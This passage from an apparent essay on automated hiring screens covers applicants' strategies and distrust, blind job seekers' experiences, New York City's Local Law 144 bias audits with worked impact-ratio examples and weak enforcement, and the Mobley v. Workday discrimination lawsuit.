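A referral, or recommendation from someone who works at the company, can let an applicant skip the automated screen. Referrals and family income were the only factors clearly linked to offers. Richer students did not report using different strategies, but they may have had better-placed contacts or been able to afford unpaid internships. One student wrote, "My father [gave] me a hiring QR code," and described getting the job after a meeting.

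Keywords may still be useful. The analysis of offers included fewer than half of the students, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and keywords might help someone get an interview without affecting the final decision. The link with referrals was only just statistically significant, and students whom employees want to recommend may be better candidates anyway. Some students may also have received offers after the autumn survey.

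Still, the pattern complicates vendors' promise to make hiring fairer. An audit could find that a résumé screener treats rich and poor applicants alike but miss the advantage of applicants who bypass it. Students who used referrals also rated automated hiring as less fair than other students did. Armstrong and Metaxa suggest that these students had learned how easily people can get around the system. If so, even people who benefit from bypassing the system may trust it less.

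### Wanting a person and wanting a reason

The students' preference for human judgment is common. Lavanchy and colleagues, in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, ran four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants who imagined being applicants considered a process driven by an algorithm less fair than one run by people, whether or not an algorithm assisted those people. They did so even when the outcome was in their favour, so resentment at being rejected does not fully explain the result. Lavanchy and colleagues suggest that participants believed an algorithm could not recognise what was unique about them.

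Human recruiters, however, may read less carefully than applicants imagine, and may have too little time to discover what is unique about each person. A human resources administrator told Lashkari and Cheng that going through a résumé took "about 12 to 20 seconds" because there were so many open positions.

Both the recruiters and the job seekers in Lashkari and Cheng's study worried about losing human contact. Job seekers wanted honest feedback after a rejection, which one called "the least you can do in exchange for their time". Recruiters also had trouble seeing how the software worked. A product manager involved in hiring wanted "at least a blog post or something describing how it works". Recruiters in this position may be unable to tell applicants why they were rejected.

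In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) gave 921 people a fictional application that ended in rejection by either AI or a human recruiter, with or without an explanation. Explanations made participants rate the outcome, the process and their treatment as fairer, and made them more willing to recommend the employer, whether AI or a human had made the decision. Malin and colleagues also cite earlier experiments that found no difference in perceived fairness between AI and human decisions, and others in which applicants considered AI fairer. Dislike of algorithms is therefore less universal than Lavanchy and colleagues' results might suggest.

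These experiments measured how fair a decision seemed, so they also show how an employer could win trust it doesn't deserve: a well-written explanation could make a bad decision look fair. An explanation would be more useful to the clerk if it gave the actual reason, such as the answer about weekend work, and let the clerk correct any errors in the form.

### The courted and the ignored

Some candidates hardly encounter automated screening because recruiters come to them. *Black Holes and Purple Squirrels* (McDonald, Damarin and colleagues, 2019) describes these candidates as one side of a divided labour market. It draws on interviews with 61 human resources professionals in two metropolitan areas in the southern United States about how they used the internet to fill jobs.

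For low-wage and general work, the recruiters advertised on large job boards and received hundreds or thousands of applications for many positions. Some called such an advertisement a "black hole" because applicants were unlikely to hear back. For specialised and managerial jobs, they searched LinkedIn for "purple squirrels", candidates with a very rare combination of skills. These people usually had jobs and were not looking for new ones.

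Employers often advertised the better jobs too, but NC State's *Study*, a summary of the research, reports a bias against people who applied for them and a preference for people who weren't looking for work. A recruiter who wants to hire an engineer sends a personal message and hopes for a reply, so the engineer can ask questions before deciding whether to trust the employer. A warehouse applicant has to hand over information in a long form first and then hope for a reply.

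The evidence about low-wage applicants comes from recruiters, who can describe how many applications they receive but not what applying is like. Ajunwa and Greene's account of applying to Target gives some idea of the hours it takes. Hourly workers may also have less time to fill out application forms and fewer contacts who could help them avoid the forms.

Older job seekers can be at a disadvantage even when they have good qualifications. The sociologist Ofer Sharone's 2024 book *The Stigma Trap* draws on research covering 539 college-educated job seekers aged 40 to 65, along with coaches and recruiters, according to Kirkus Reviews. Many of the job seekers had assumed after long careers that employers would recognise their qualifications and hire them quickly. According to UMass, where he teaches, Sharone argues that many employers prefer applicants who already have jobs, although most people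 lose theirs for reasons unrelated to their performance. Software can apply this preference efficiently if an employer uses it to filter out applicants with gaps in employment. But software can also help applicants. In Li and colleagues' study, one with 20 years' experience got onto a shortlist because the company used test scores.

Migrants may face readers who don't know how to interpret their résumés. The product manager in Lashkari and Cheng's study claimed they could tell a loner from a team player in a Canadian or French résumé, but said of an Indian one that "it's much harder to make that difference". One job seeker in the study doubted that speech technology could handle different accents. These remarks suggest that recruiters may misread unfamiliar résumé conventions and that software may misinterpret unfamiliar speech, but they are too few to establish which risk is worse.

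### Blind applicants and the hidden filter

Disabled applicants may be unable to use application forms at all. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers could complete applications on their own. Some forms time out or do not work with screen readers, which turn text into speech. Imteyaz and colleagues interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people between June and September 2024, seven of whom had jobs.

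Many job seekers believed that keyword filters screened their applications before a person read them. One pasted job descriptions into a word cloud generator to find the most frequent words, then used them in the cover letter. This also meant not having to remember a long advertisement. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. Friends in the blind community shared tips about such tools, and one participant found these friends more useful than the career office.

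Participants also feared that software judged the visual layout of their résumés. This fear is understandable, because they could not check the layout themselves as a sighted applicant could. One expected to miss jobs because "the bots won't pick me up" and there would be no chance to explain how a blind person does the work differently. Participants had not seen the employers' software, so their accounts are evidence of what they believed and did, not of how the software scored them.

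AI sometimes made these applicants' self-descriptions worse. LinkedIn's writing tool kept adding programming languages that one participant didn't know, and emphasised psychology when the participant wanted to emphasise experience with data. Applicants who use such a tool to save effort then have to correct what it writes.

Imteyaz and colleagues call the use of AI to get past filters "strategic counter-navigation" and interpret it as a way for applicants to regain some power. It does give them some power, but it also disciplines them, as smiling at a webcam does, because they have to guess the norm and conform to it. Applicants do the extra work, and employers get applications that look more alike. Refusing to use AI is a clearer form of resistance. One participant avoided it because she didn't want employers to use it on her, and she hoped to set an example. She was unemployed and had sent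 more than 20 applications in the past year, so refusing could have hurt her chances of getting a job.

### Blaming oneself or the system

Sharone's earlier research helps explain how people interpret unexplained rejections. For *Why Do Unemployed Americans Blame Themselves While Israelis Blame the System?*, Sharone (2013) interviewed 57 white-collar job seekers around San Francisco in 2005 and 48 around Tel Aviv in 2006, kept in touch with them, and observed support groups in both places. Job seekers in both places blamed outside forces, such as a weak economy, for the loss of their last job, but they differed over why they couldn't find another.

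Most of the Americans came to feel that something was wrong with them. They played what Sharone calls the "chemistry game", in which success seems to depend on getting on well with people at interviews and networking events. They rewrote their résumés to suit each company's culture and rehearsed short speeches about themselves. When this failed, they blamed first their technique and later their character. "I can't help myself feeling, what's wrong with me?" said one who knew that the economy was bad.

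The Israelis played the "specs game", in which staffing agencies compared them with a checklist of skills and credentials. Of the 48, 44 had also taken day-long pre-employment tests. These covered maths and logic, and included vaguer exercises meant to measure cooperation and leadership. One applicant asked, "How can I know what kind of tree they want me to draw?" Applicants felt invisible and helpless, but they blamed the system for not looking at them properly.

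Sharone argues that people blame themselves when an outcome is uncertain and they believe their own choices largely determine it. National culture alone doesn't explain the contrast well, because both countries had individualistic and structural ways of talking about unemployment. The contrast also persisted among occupations with the same unemployment rate. But a comparison of two regions can't fully separate the effect of hiring practices from other differences between them. About half of the interviewees came from support groups, and the American groups spent much of their time on self-presentation, which may have encouraged the self-blame Sharone found there.

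Job seekers who take a rejection as proof of their own flaws still trust the employer's judgment, while those who blame the system have withdrawn that trust and kept more confidence in themselves. Sharone writes in *It's not just the economy* (Fortune, 2014) that discouraged Americans often stopped searching, while Israelis carried on as though playing a lottery. Distrust may therefore protect job seekers from discouragement.

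Automated screening resembles the specs game, so under Sharone's theory it should lead more Americans to blame the system. Some of the blind job seekers did. "You're gone in a second," one said of automatic filters, adding that an applicant might be perfectly qualified. But the same person was still hurt by rejection and found it dystopian that "my worthiness as a human" should depend on passing through a series of automated gates.

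Advice about keywords may also bring self-blame back. Applicants who believe that the right words will get them through may take a rejection to mean they chose the wrong ones. Sharone warns that telling people to "take control" of their search can motivate them at first but make them blame themselves after months of failure. The same filter could produce either kind of blame, depending on whether applicants think they can beat it. This is an inference from the theory, since Sharone's interviews took place long before applicants could ask a chatbot to rewrite a résumé.

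If 20 employers use the same vendor's model and all reject an applicant, the rejections may be much closer to a single assessment than to 20 separate ones. Repeated rejection can also mislead the applicant, who may reasonably conclude that 20 different judges found the same fault.

### Distrust of the software and of the employer

Applicants who distrust the software believe it makes mistakes, such as missing an equivalent skill, while those who distrust the employer doubt its intentions or its respect for applicants. The two kinds of distrust often occur together, but better software would only help with the first. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between wanting safeguards such as appeals because they may correct errors and wanting them because they may show that the employer takes applicants seriously.

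Distrust can also spread from the software to the employer. One blind participant with a full-time job said that barriers at the application stage showed that the organisation did not prioritise accessibility, and wondered "what other roadblocks would I face if I did accept the position?" This inference is reasonable because the employer chose the form and could have tested it with a screen reader. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. The result doesn't show whether they feared bad scores or disliked what the choice of tool suggested about the employer.

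Screening software can work as intended and still exclude people unfairly if the employer asks an irrelevant question. The participant who refused to use AI worried about forms that ask whether an applicant drives. The question is fair if the job involves deliveries. But if an employer includes it out of habit when hiring for an office job, the software will reject every blind applicant, and an audit of its accuracy would find no mistake.

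Human review might repair both kinds of distrust. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. This fits the Philadelphia students' preference for human checks on rejections. But a manager who only confirms that the applicant ticked "no" will reach the same result as the software. The manager would have to ask why the form contains the question in order to help the blind applicant for the office job.

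## New York City's bias audit law

Rejected applicants can rarely find out whether the software that screened them treats some groups worse than others. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to check for this and publish the results. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city put it into effect in July 2023. It was the first law to require independent audits of commercial hiring algorithms.

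### What employers have to do

The law applies to hiring and promotion for jobs in the city, including remote jobs that report to an office there. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a result such as a score or ranking, but only if the tool replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

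- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had pointed to

An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

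The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it would not help a blind applicant who is rejected for an office job because of a question about driving. Vendors have no duties under the law, partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

Suppose our hospital group is in New York and buys a tool that scores payroll applicants. The tool needs an audit if the group rejects everyone who scores below 60, but not if the recruiter treats the score as one consideration and gives more weight to experience. The group itself decides which case applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge its decision. Even an honest employer could get this wrong, because recruiters may rely on an algorithm more than they admit, as they did in Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's experiment.

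### The impact ratio

The audit compares selection rates. "Selection" here means moving a candidate to the next stage, which may be well before a job offer.

selection rate = people selected ÷ people considered

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If the hospital group's tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women, the selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women. The women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

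Under the American four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice unlawfully disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The ratio alone does not establish whether discrimination occurred. Selecting three more women would have brought the hospital group's ratio to exactly 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might be breaking others.

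Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 110 of the 200 men and 65 of the 150 women score above it, the rates are 55% and about 43%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.79. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, the gap in that group could be much larger or smaller than at the median.

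The law also requires auditors to look at combinations of sex and race because separate comparisons can hide large differences. In this invented example, a tool assesses 100 people in each combination:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Racial group A | 50 | 30 |
| Racial group B | 30 | 50 |

The tool selects 40% of men, 40% of women and 40% of each racial group, so the separate ratios for sex and race are all 1.0. But it selects 30% of women in group A, compared with 50% of the most-selected combination of sex and race, so their ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6.

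Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because selection rates are unstable in small groups. In a group of 15 people, selecting one more changes the rate by almost 7 percentage points. But the exception means that the smallest minorities may get no information about how a tool treats them.

### When the audit stops at the tool

An employer's screening tool can have an acceptable ratio even when the hiring process as a whole does not. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, a tool screens them, and managers choose whom to interview from those who pass.

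| Step | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool passes | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Managers interview | 100 of 500 (20%) | 72 of 450 (16%) | 0.80 |
| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) | 0.72 |

Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the whole process. This is below four-fifths even though neither step is, and an audit of the tool alone would show 0.90. Such an audit would also have missed the disparity at the Swedish food retailer. Managers could instead favour the group that the tool disadvantages, bringing the overall ratio closer to 1.

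*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, points out that the law and its rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool, the whole decision process or some part of it. Bias can also enter at earlier stages of hiring. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) gives the example of a company that corrects its résumé-ranking software for gender bias but finds candidates with a sourcing tool that mostly contacts men, and the ranking software can't select women who never applied.

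### Auditors at work

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. They sent 42 invitations to people they found through published audits, their own contacts and earlier interviewees. Some firms that had published audits declined to take part.

Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but considered it ineffective. Clients often asked first whether an audit was a good use of resources. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools it covers. Groves and colleagues also read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to delete the "substantially assist" condition, but the city kept it, as industry had asked.

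Interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for an audit, some did the calculations and wrote the report, some advised on how to fix a tool, and some certified other people's audits. Many worked for clients they already knew. One argued that this helped, because clients with better data practices allowed a better audit. Others thought that anyone who gave advice could not be an independent auditor, and two noted that American law strictly limits the other services a financial auditor may sell to a company it audits. A few employers had asked another in-house department to do the audit and called it independent.

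The calculations were simple, but the data were hard to get. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the records, and one auditor had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get them. The same auditor said the city gave so little guidance on sampling that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools could not be biased. Auditors sometimes guessed these characteristics from names, although the rules forbid it. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half of Americans are, but an impact ratio calculated from that assumption cannot show whether the tool is biased.

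When results were bad, one auditor's clients went through something like "the stages of grief", first claiming that they must have supplied the wrong data. The law requires the audit but doesn't require anyone to fix the problems it finds, so clients who accepted the results could decide what to do next.

These accounts come from people who earn money from audits and might earn more under a stricter law. Their complaints about scope fit that interest, but their admissions about guesswork and easily manipulated samples are more convincing because they don't.

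### Searching for the results

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find what employers were required to publish. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample came mainly from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about checkout or warehouse jobs. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

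| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both a notice and an audit. The students often ran out of time, after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. The rest included privacy notices, diversity statements and pay reports. Some employers also send the notice only after a person applies, and the students did not apply.

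Nobody outside the companies can know whether the 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, may be waiting for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which a missing document cannot be interpreted as a violation, "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

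The audits that Wright and colleagues found looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Another 20% of ratios were missing because of the 2% exception, and most of these concerned indigenous groups. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they could not establish why.

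Withholding a bad audit may cost an employer less than publishing it. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more. Employers with bad results have good reason not to publish them, so the published ratios are poor evidence about hiring software in general.

More audits appeared later. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they knew of that employers or others had published by early November 2024. That is still few for a city with many thousands of employers, but nobody knows how many there should be, for the reason given above.

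### Enforcement up to the end of 2026

Wright and colleagues could not order an employer to explain a missing audit. The city department could investigate complaints but did little. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

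The department had received very few complaints. This may be because calls were misrouted, or because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know the employer used. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) lists the Comptroller's recommendations, which included testing why people so rarely complain and looking for violations without waiting for complaints. The department agreed to most of them.

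By November 2026 the department had more staff, a bigger budget and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) includes algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. WilmerHale is a law firm that sells help with such investigations, so it has a reason to stress the risk, but the department does have more staff and money. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change the duties of private employers.

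The four-fifths benchmark comes from employee selection guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, has used for decades but may now withdraw. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that these guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw them went to the White House for review. According to the law firm Ogletree, the official timetable listed a final decision for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

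Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that withdrawing the guidelines would not abolish liability for disparate impact. According to Allen and Timko's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, New York is one of four states that have recently written such liability into their own law. But Local Law 144 has no threshold of its own and relies on employers' fear of other laws to make them fix bad tools. The same fear discourages them from publishing bad results. If federal enforcement weakens, employers may become a little more willing to publish results and less worried about what those results show.

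### Whether a tool measures anything

If the hospital group chose payroll applicants by lottery from a large pool, every demographic group's impact ratio would be close to 1.0. The lottery would pass a bias audit, but the hospital would learn nothing about who can run a payroll. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The impact ratio can't show whether it does. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. A tool that gave everyone such scores would appear unbiased in an audit.

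Sloane and colleagues argue that audits should therefore examine the claims behind a tool as well as its results. They propose a matrix of seven elements for an auditor to fill in from sales material, interviews with developers and hiring managers, inspection of the software, and historical research. Their entries for Humantic, a tool that infers personality from what people have written about themselves, show how it works:

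| Element | What the auditor asks | Entry for Humantic |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring system | What is the tool called? | Humantic |
| Funnel stage | Where in hiring does the employer use it? | Screening |
| Goal | What is it for? | Assessing personality |
| Data | What information does it use? | Résumé, LinkedIn and Twitter profiles |
| Function | What does it do with the data? | Matches people to jobs by personality profile |
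| Assumption | Why should that work? | Personality predicts fit with a job |
| Epistemological roots | Where does the assumption come from, and who has criticised it? | The theory that personality is stable and predicts performance |

Most audits deal with the goal, data and function. The last two rows concern construct validity, or how far a measurement behaves as the theory behind it predicts. For example, if personality hardly changes, a tool that measures it should give the same person nearly the same result from a PDF as from a plain text file. An outside auditor can check this without seeing the code by submitting the same résumés in different formats. If the results vary widely, the tool is not measuring a stable trait, whatever its impact ratio.

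A tool could pass this test and still be consistently wrong. A person's shoe size, for example, is stable but doesn't predict how well they would do a payroll job. An employer would also need to check whether people with higher scores do the job better, as Kelan recommends.

The historical part of the matrix is harder to use. Sloane and colleagues trace the games made by the vendor Pymetrics to eugenics, through the idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it. This history gives an auditor good reason to be suspicious of the claim, but a measure's origins don't determine whether it predicts performance. The matrix was also only a proposal. Sloane and colleagues filled it in from public information and historical research, and wanted later research to find out whether using it reduces harm.

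Some auditors already assess more than the impact ratio. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes criteria for Local Law 144 audits that draw on practitioners' experience of assessing ethical risks as well as testing for bias, because mathematical tests alone miss some of a biased tool's effects. However, employers that only want to comply with the law can still buy the simpler audit.

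### Auditing the recruiters' work

A valid and even-handed tool can still end up in an unfair process. Communications of the ACM's *Boolean Clashes*, an opinion piece in a computing magazine, argues that regulators should examine how recruiters work as well as what the machine produces. Its example is the Boolean search, in which a recruiter joins keywords with AND, OR and NOT. Someone looking for our payroll clerk might type

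payroll AND (hospital OR clinic) NOT intern

In a traditional database, a search returns exactly the profiles that match, so a recruiter who gets too few can change one word and see what difference it makes. AI-driven search interprets the words instead. A recruiter who needs someone in New York City for tax reasons may get people in Hoboken, New Jersey, at the top of the list. A few hours later the same search may return people from the Hudson Valley, and the recruiter can't tell why.

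Some recruiters respond by trying to confuse the software. They enter many different searches, save all the results in a spreadsheet and review them by hand. They may guess candidates' gender or race from their location or education, often to make the pool more diverse. These guesses may help or harm a candidate, but an audit of the search tool's output would miss them because recruiters make them while working in the spreadsheet.

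The piece does not report how many recruiters do this. Its proposal would also take a lot of work, since someone would have to watch recruiters or reconstruct their decisions. An easier first step would be to calculate the impact ratio at every stage and for the whole process. That would have revealed the pattern in the Swedish company, though not the reason for it.

Local Law 144 already takes recruiters' work into account in one respect, by requiring an audit only if a tool weighs heavily enough in their decisions. But the employer reports how recruiters use the tool, and no auditor has to check that report. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by stating that people make the real decision, even though those people may be the larger source of bias.

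### An appearance of trustworthiness, or a first step

Before the law took effect, Sloane and colleagues warned that weak audit rules could lead to "accountability-washing", in which a company deflects scrutiny by pointing to an audit that establishes very little. The later evidence mostly supports them. Employers decide whether the law covers them, auditors can choose data that makes the software look fairer, and bad results can go unpublished. A reader who took the published ratios at face value would trust hiring software more than the auditors do.

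However, the audits are more likely to mislead employers shopping for software than job seekers, who are unlikely to find them when trained students seldom could. Five of the 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found came from vendors, which the law does not require to publish anything. Vendors that pay for audits anyway presumably expect them to help sales.

Defenders of the law reply that a weak rule can lead to a better one. One auditor compared the law to pancakes, telling Groves and colleagues that "the first one is always pretty awful". Another said that clients had begun to think about responsible AI because of the law. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it may do the most good by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer's decision to give up its tools in New York City is slight evidence for this, though nobody knows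 whether the people who replaced the software are fairer.

Publishing the audits has also helped outsiders criticise the law. The Comptroller was able to recheck the posted audits and show that the city had missed problems. But a job applicant who finds an impact ratio of 0.95 can't ask which applicants the auditor counted, whereas the railway companies Porter describes could question the Army engineers' methods.

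Several proposed changes would address this directly. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They would also put all audits in one public place and have employers report on the human alternative, so that applicants could compare the two. Groves and colleagues want duties for vendors and professional standards for auditors. These changes would make a missing audit informative and a good one harder to fake.

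Early signs are mixed on whether lawmakers will build on Local Law 144. The city has strengthened enforcement. Connecticut's new law on hiring tools borrows from New York's and requires notices to applicants, but it leaves out the mandatory audit.

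## The Workday lawsuit and the question of who is responsible

New York City's law places duties on employers but not on vendors. In February 2023, however, Derek Mobley sued a vendor, Workday, and none of the employers that had turned him down. Workday is a Californian company whose software many employers use to collect and screen applications. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), his was the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening software. The rulings so far decide whom job applicants may sue and under which laws, but not whether Workday's software discriminates.

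### What Mobley alleges

Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), the judge's ruling on whether the case could go ahead, summarises his complaint. Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and every application failed.

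He would typically click on an advertisement on a site such as LinkedIn, reach a Workday page on the employer's website, create an account and upload his résumé. The résumé showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so anyone could infer his age, race and sex. Some employers also required personality tests, which he says people with depression are likely to do worse on. He once applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and got a rejection less than an hour later. He also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard that, he says, required the same qualifications as the contract job he already had there. The company turned him down the next month.

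A hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose each job attracts 140 equally good applicants, roughly the recent British average for graduate vacancies. Someone who applies for 100 such jobs has a 49% chance of getting no offer (139/140 to the power of 100). But if each employer interviews six people, the chance of getting no interviews is only about 1%. Mobley says he was rejected at the screening stage, and that is more striking than the number of rejections. Even so, 1% of all job seekers is a lot of people, and they are the most likely to sue.

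Unum's quick rejection may have come from a simple rule the company had set, but Judge Rita Lin did not have to settle this. At such an early stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they plausibly show that the law was broken. She found that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation that Workday trained its software on biased data, met this standard.

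### What the court has decided

American discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and a software company does not look much like either. Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that Workday belonged to any category the law covers. Mobley then filed a fuller complaint, and the EEOC (2024) submitted a brief supporting him.

In July 2024 Lin accepted the theory that Workday could be the employers' *agent*. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination all include "any agent" of an employer in their definition of an employer. Employers have traditionally rejected candidates themselves, and Lin reasoned that they can't escape liability by handing this task to someone else. According to the law firm Seyfarth, she contrasted Workday with spreadsheet and email programs, to which nobody has delegated responsibility. She also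 refused to treat software differently from a human screener. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, she wrote that doing so could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. Mobley's remaining claims are about disparate impact, for which he doesn't have to prove intent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* follow the case through these rulings:

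| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Applicants may sue Workday as the employers' agent |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over may join the age claim |
| July 2025 | The age claim includes people assessed with HiredScore, a product Workday acquired in 2024 |
| March 2026 | The federal age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees |
| May 2026 | Workday may keep its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs |
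| June 2026 | Claims under California law may go ahead |
| July 2026 | Workday may not appeal immediately against the ruling on applicants and age |

The age claim is a collective action, which people must opt into. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) opened it to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". The standard at this stage is low, and the order's only direct effect was to have eligible people notified. Workday can still ask the court to break up the group after both sides exchange evidence. KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* gives the deadline for joining as March 7, 2026.

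News reports often mention 1.1 billion applications. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that Workday told the court its system had rejected about this many in the period, while an essay in the Stanford Law Review's online edition describes them as applications that Workday processed. Either way, the figure is a count of applications, and one person may have sent hundreds. It also doesn't measure how many applications AI assessed.

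The June 2026 ruling widened the case. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law didn't cover people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin replied that the plaintiffs accused Workday of wrongdoing at its California headquarters, where it allegedly designed and ran the tools. Under California's law, Workday is also directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin removed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

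The plaintiffs have also caused some of their own setbacks. Law360 reports that in January 2026 Lin said evidence suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

### Workday's defence

Workday says the claims are false and its tools don't make hiring decisions. It told Claims Journal that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups. In court it argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. It also said customers can switch its AI features on or off, or ignore them.

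One of these features, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, compares them, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin saw no reason not to count this as assessing applicants, and pointed out that Workday's website advertised "job recommendations". She wrote that the software may still play a part in the decision even if it can't reject anyone by itself.

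Workday may be right that many customers switched the labels off, or that their recruiters read every "low" application. But a label can influence people who feel free to ignore it, as Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's experiment with French recruiters showed.

The claim to look only at qualifications resembles Retorio's claim that its models were "blind" and has the same weakness. One plaintiff, who has asthma and survived cancer, alleges that screening tools can detect signs of illness such as medical leave. According to HR Dive, Lin first dismissed this plaintiff's disability claim but allowed it after the plaintiffs added these details.

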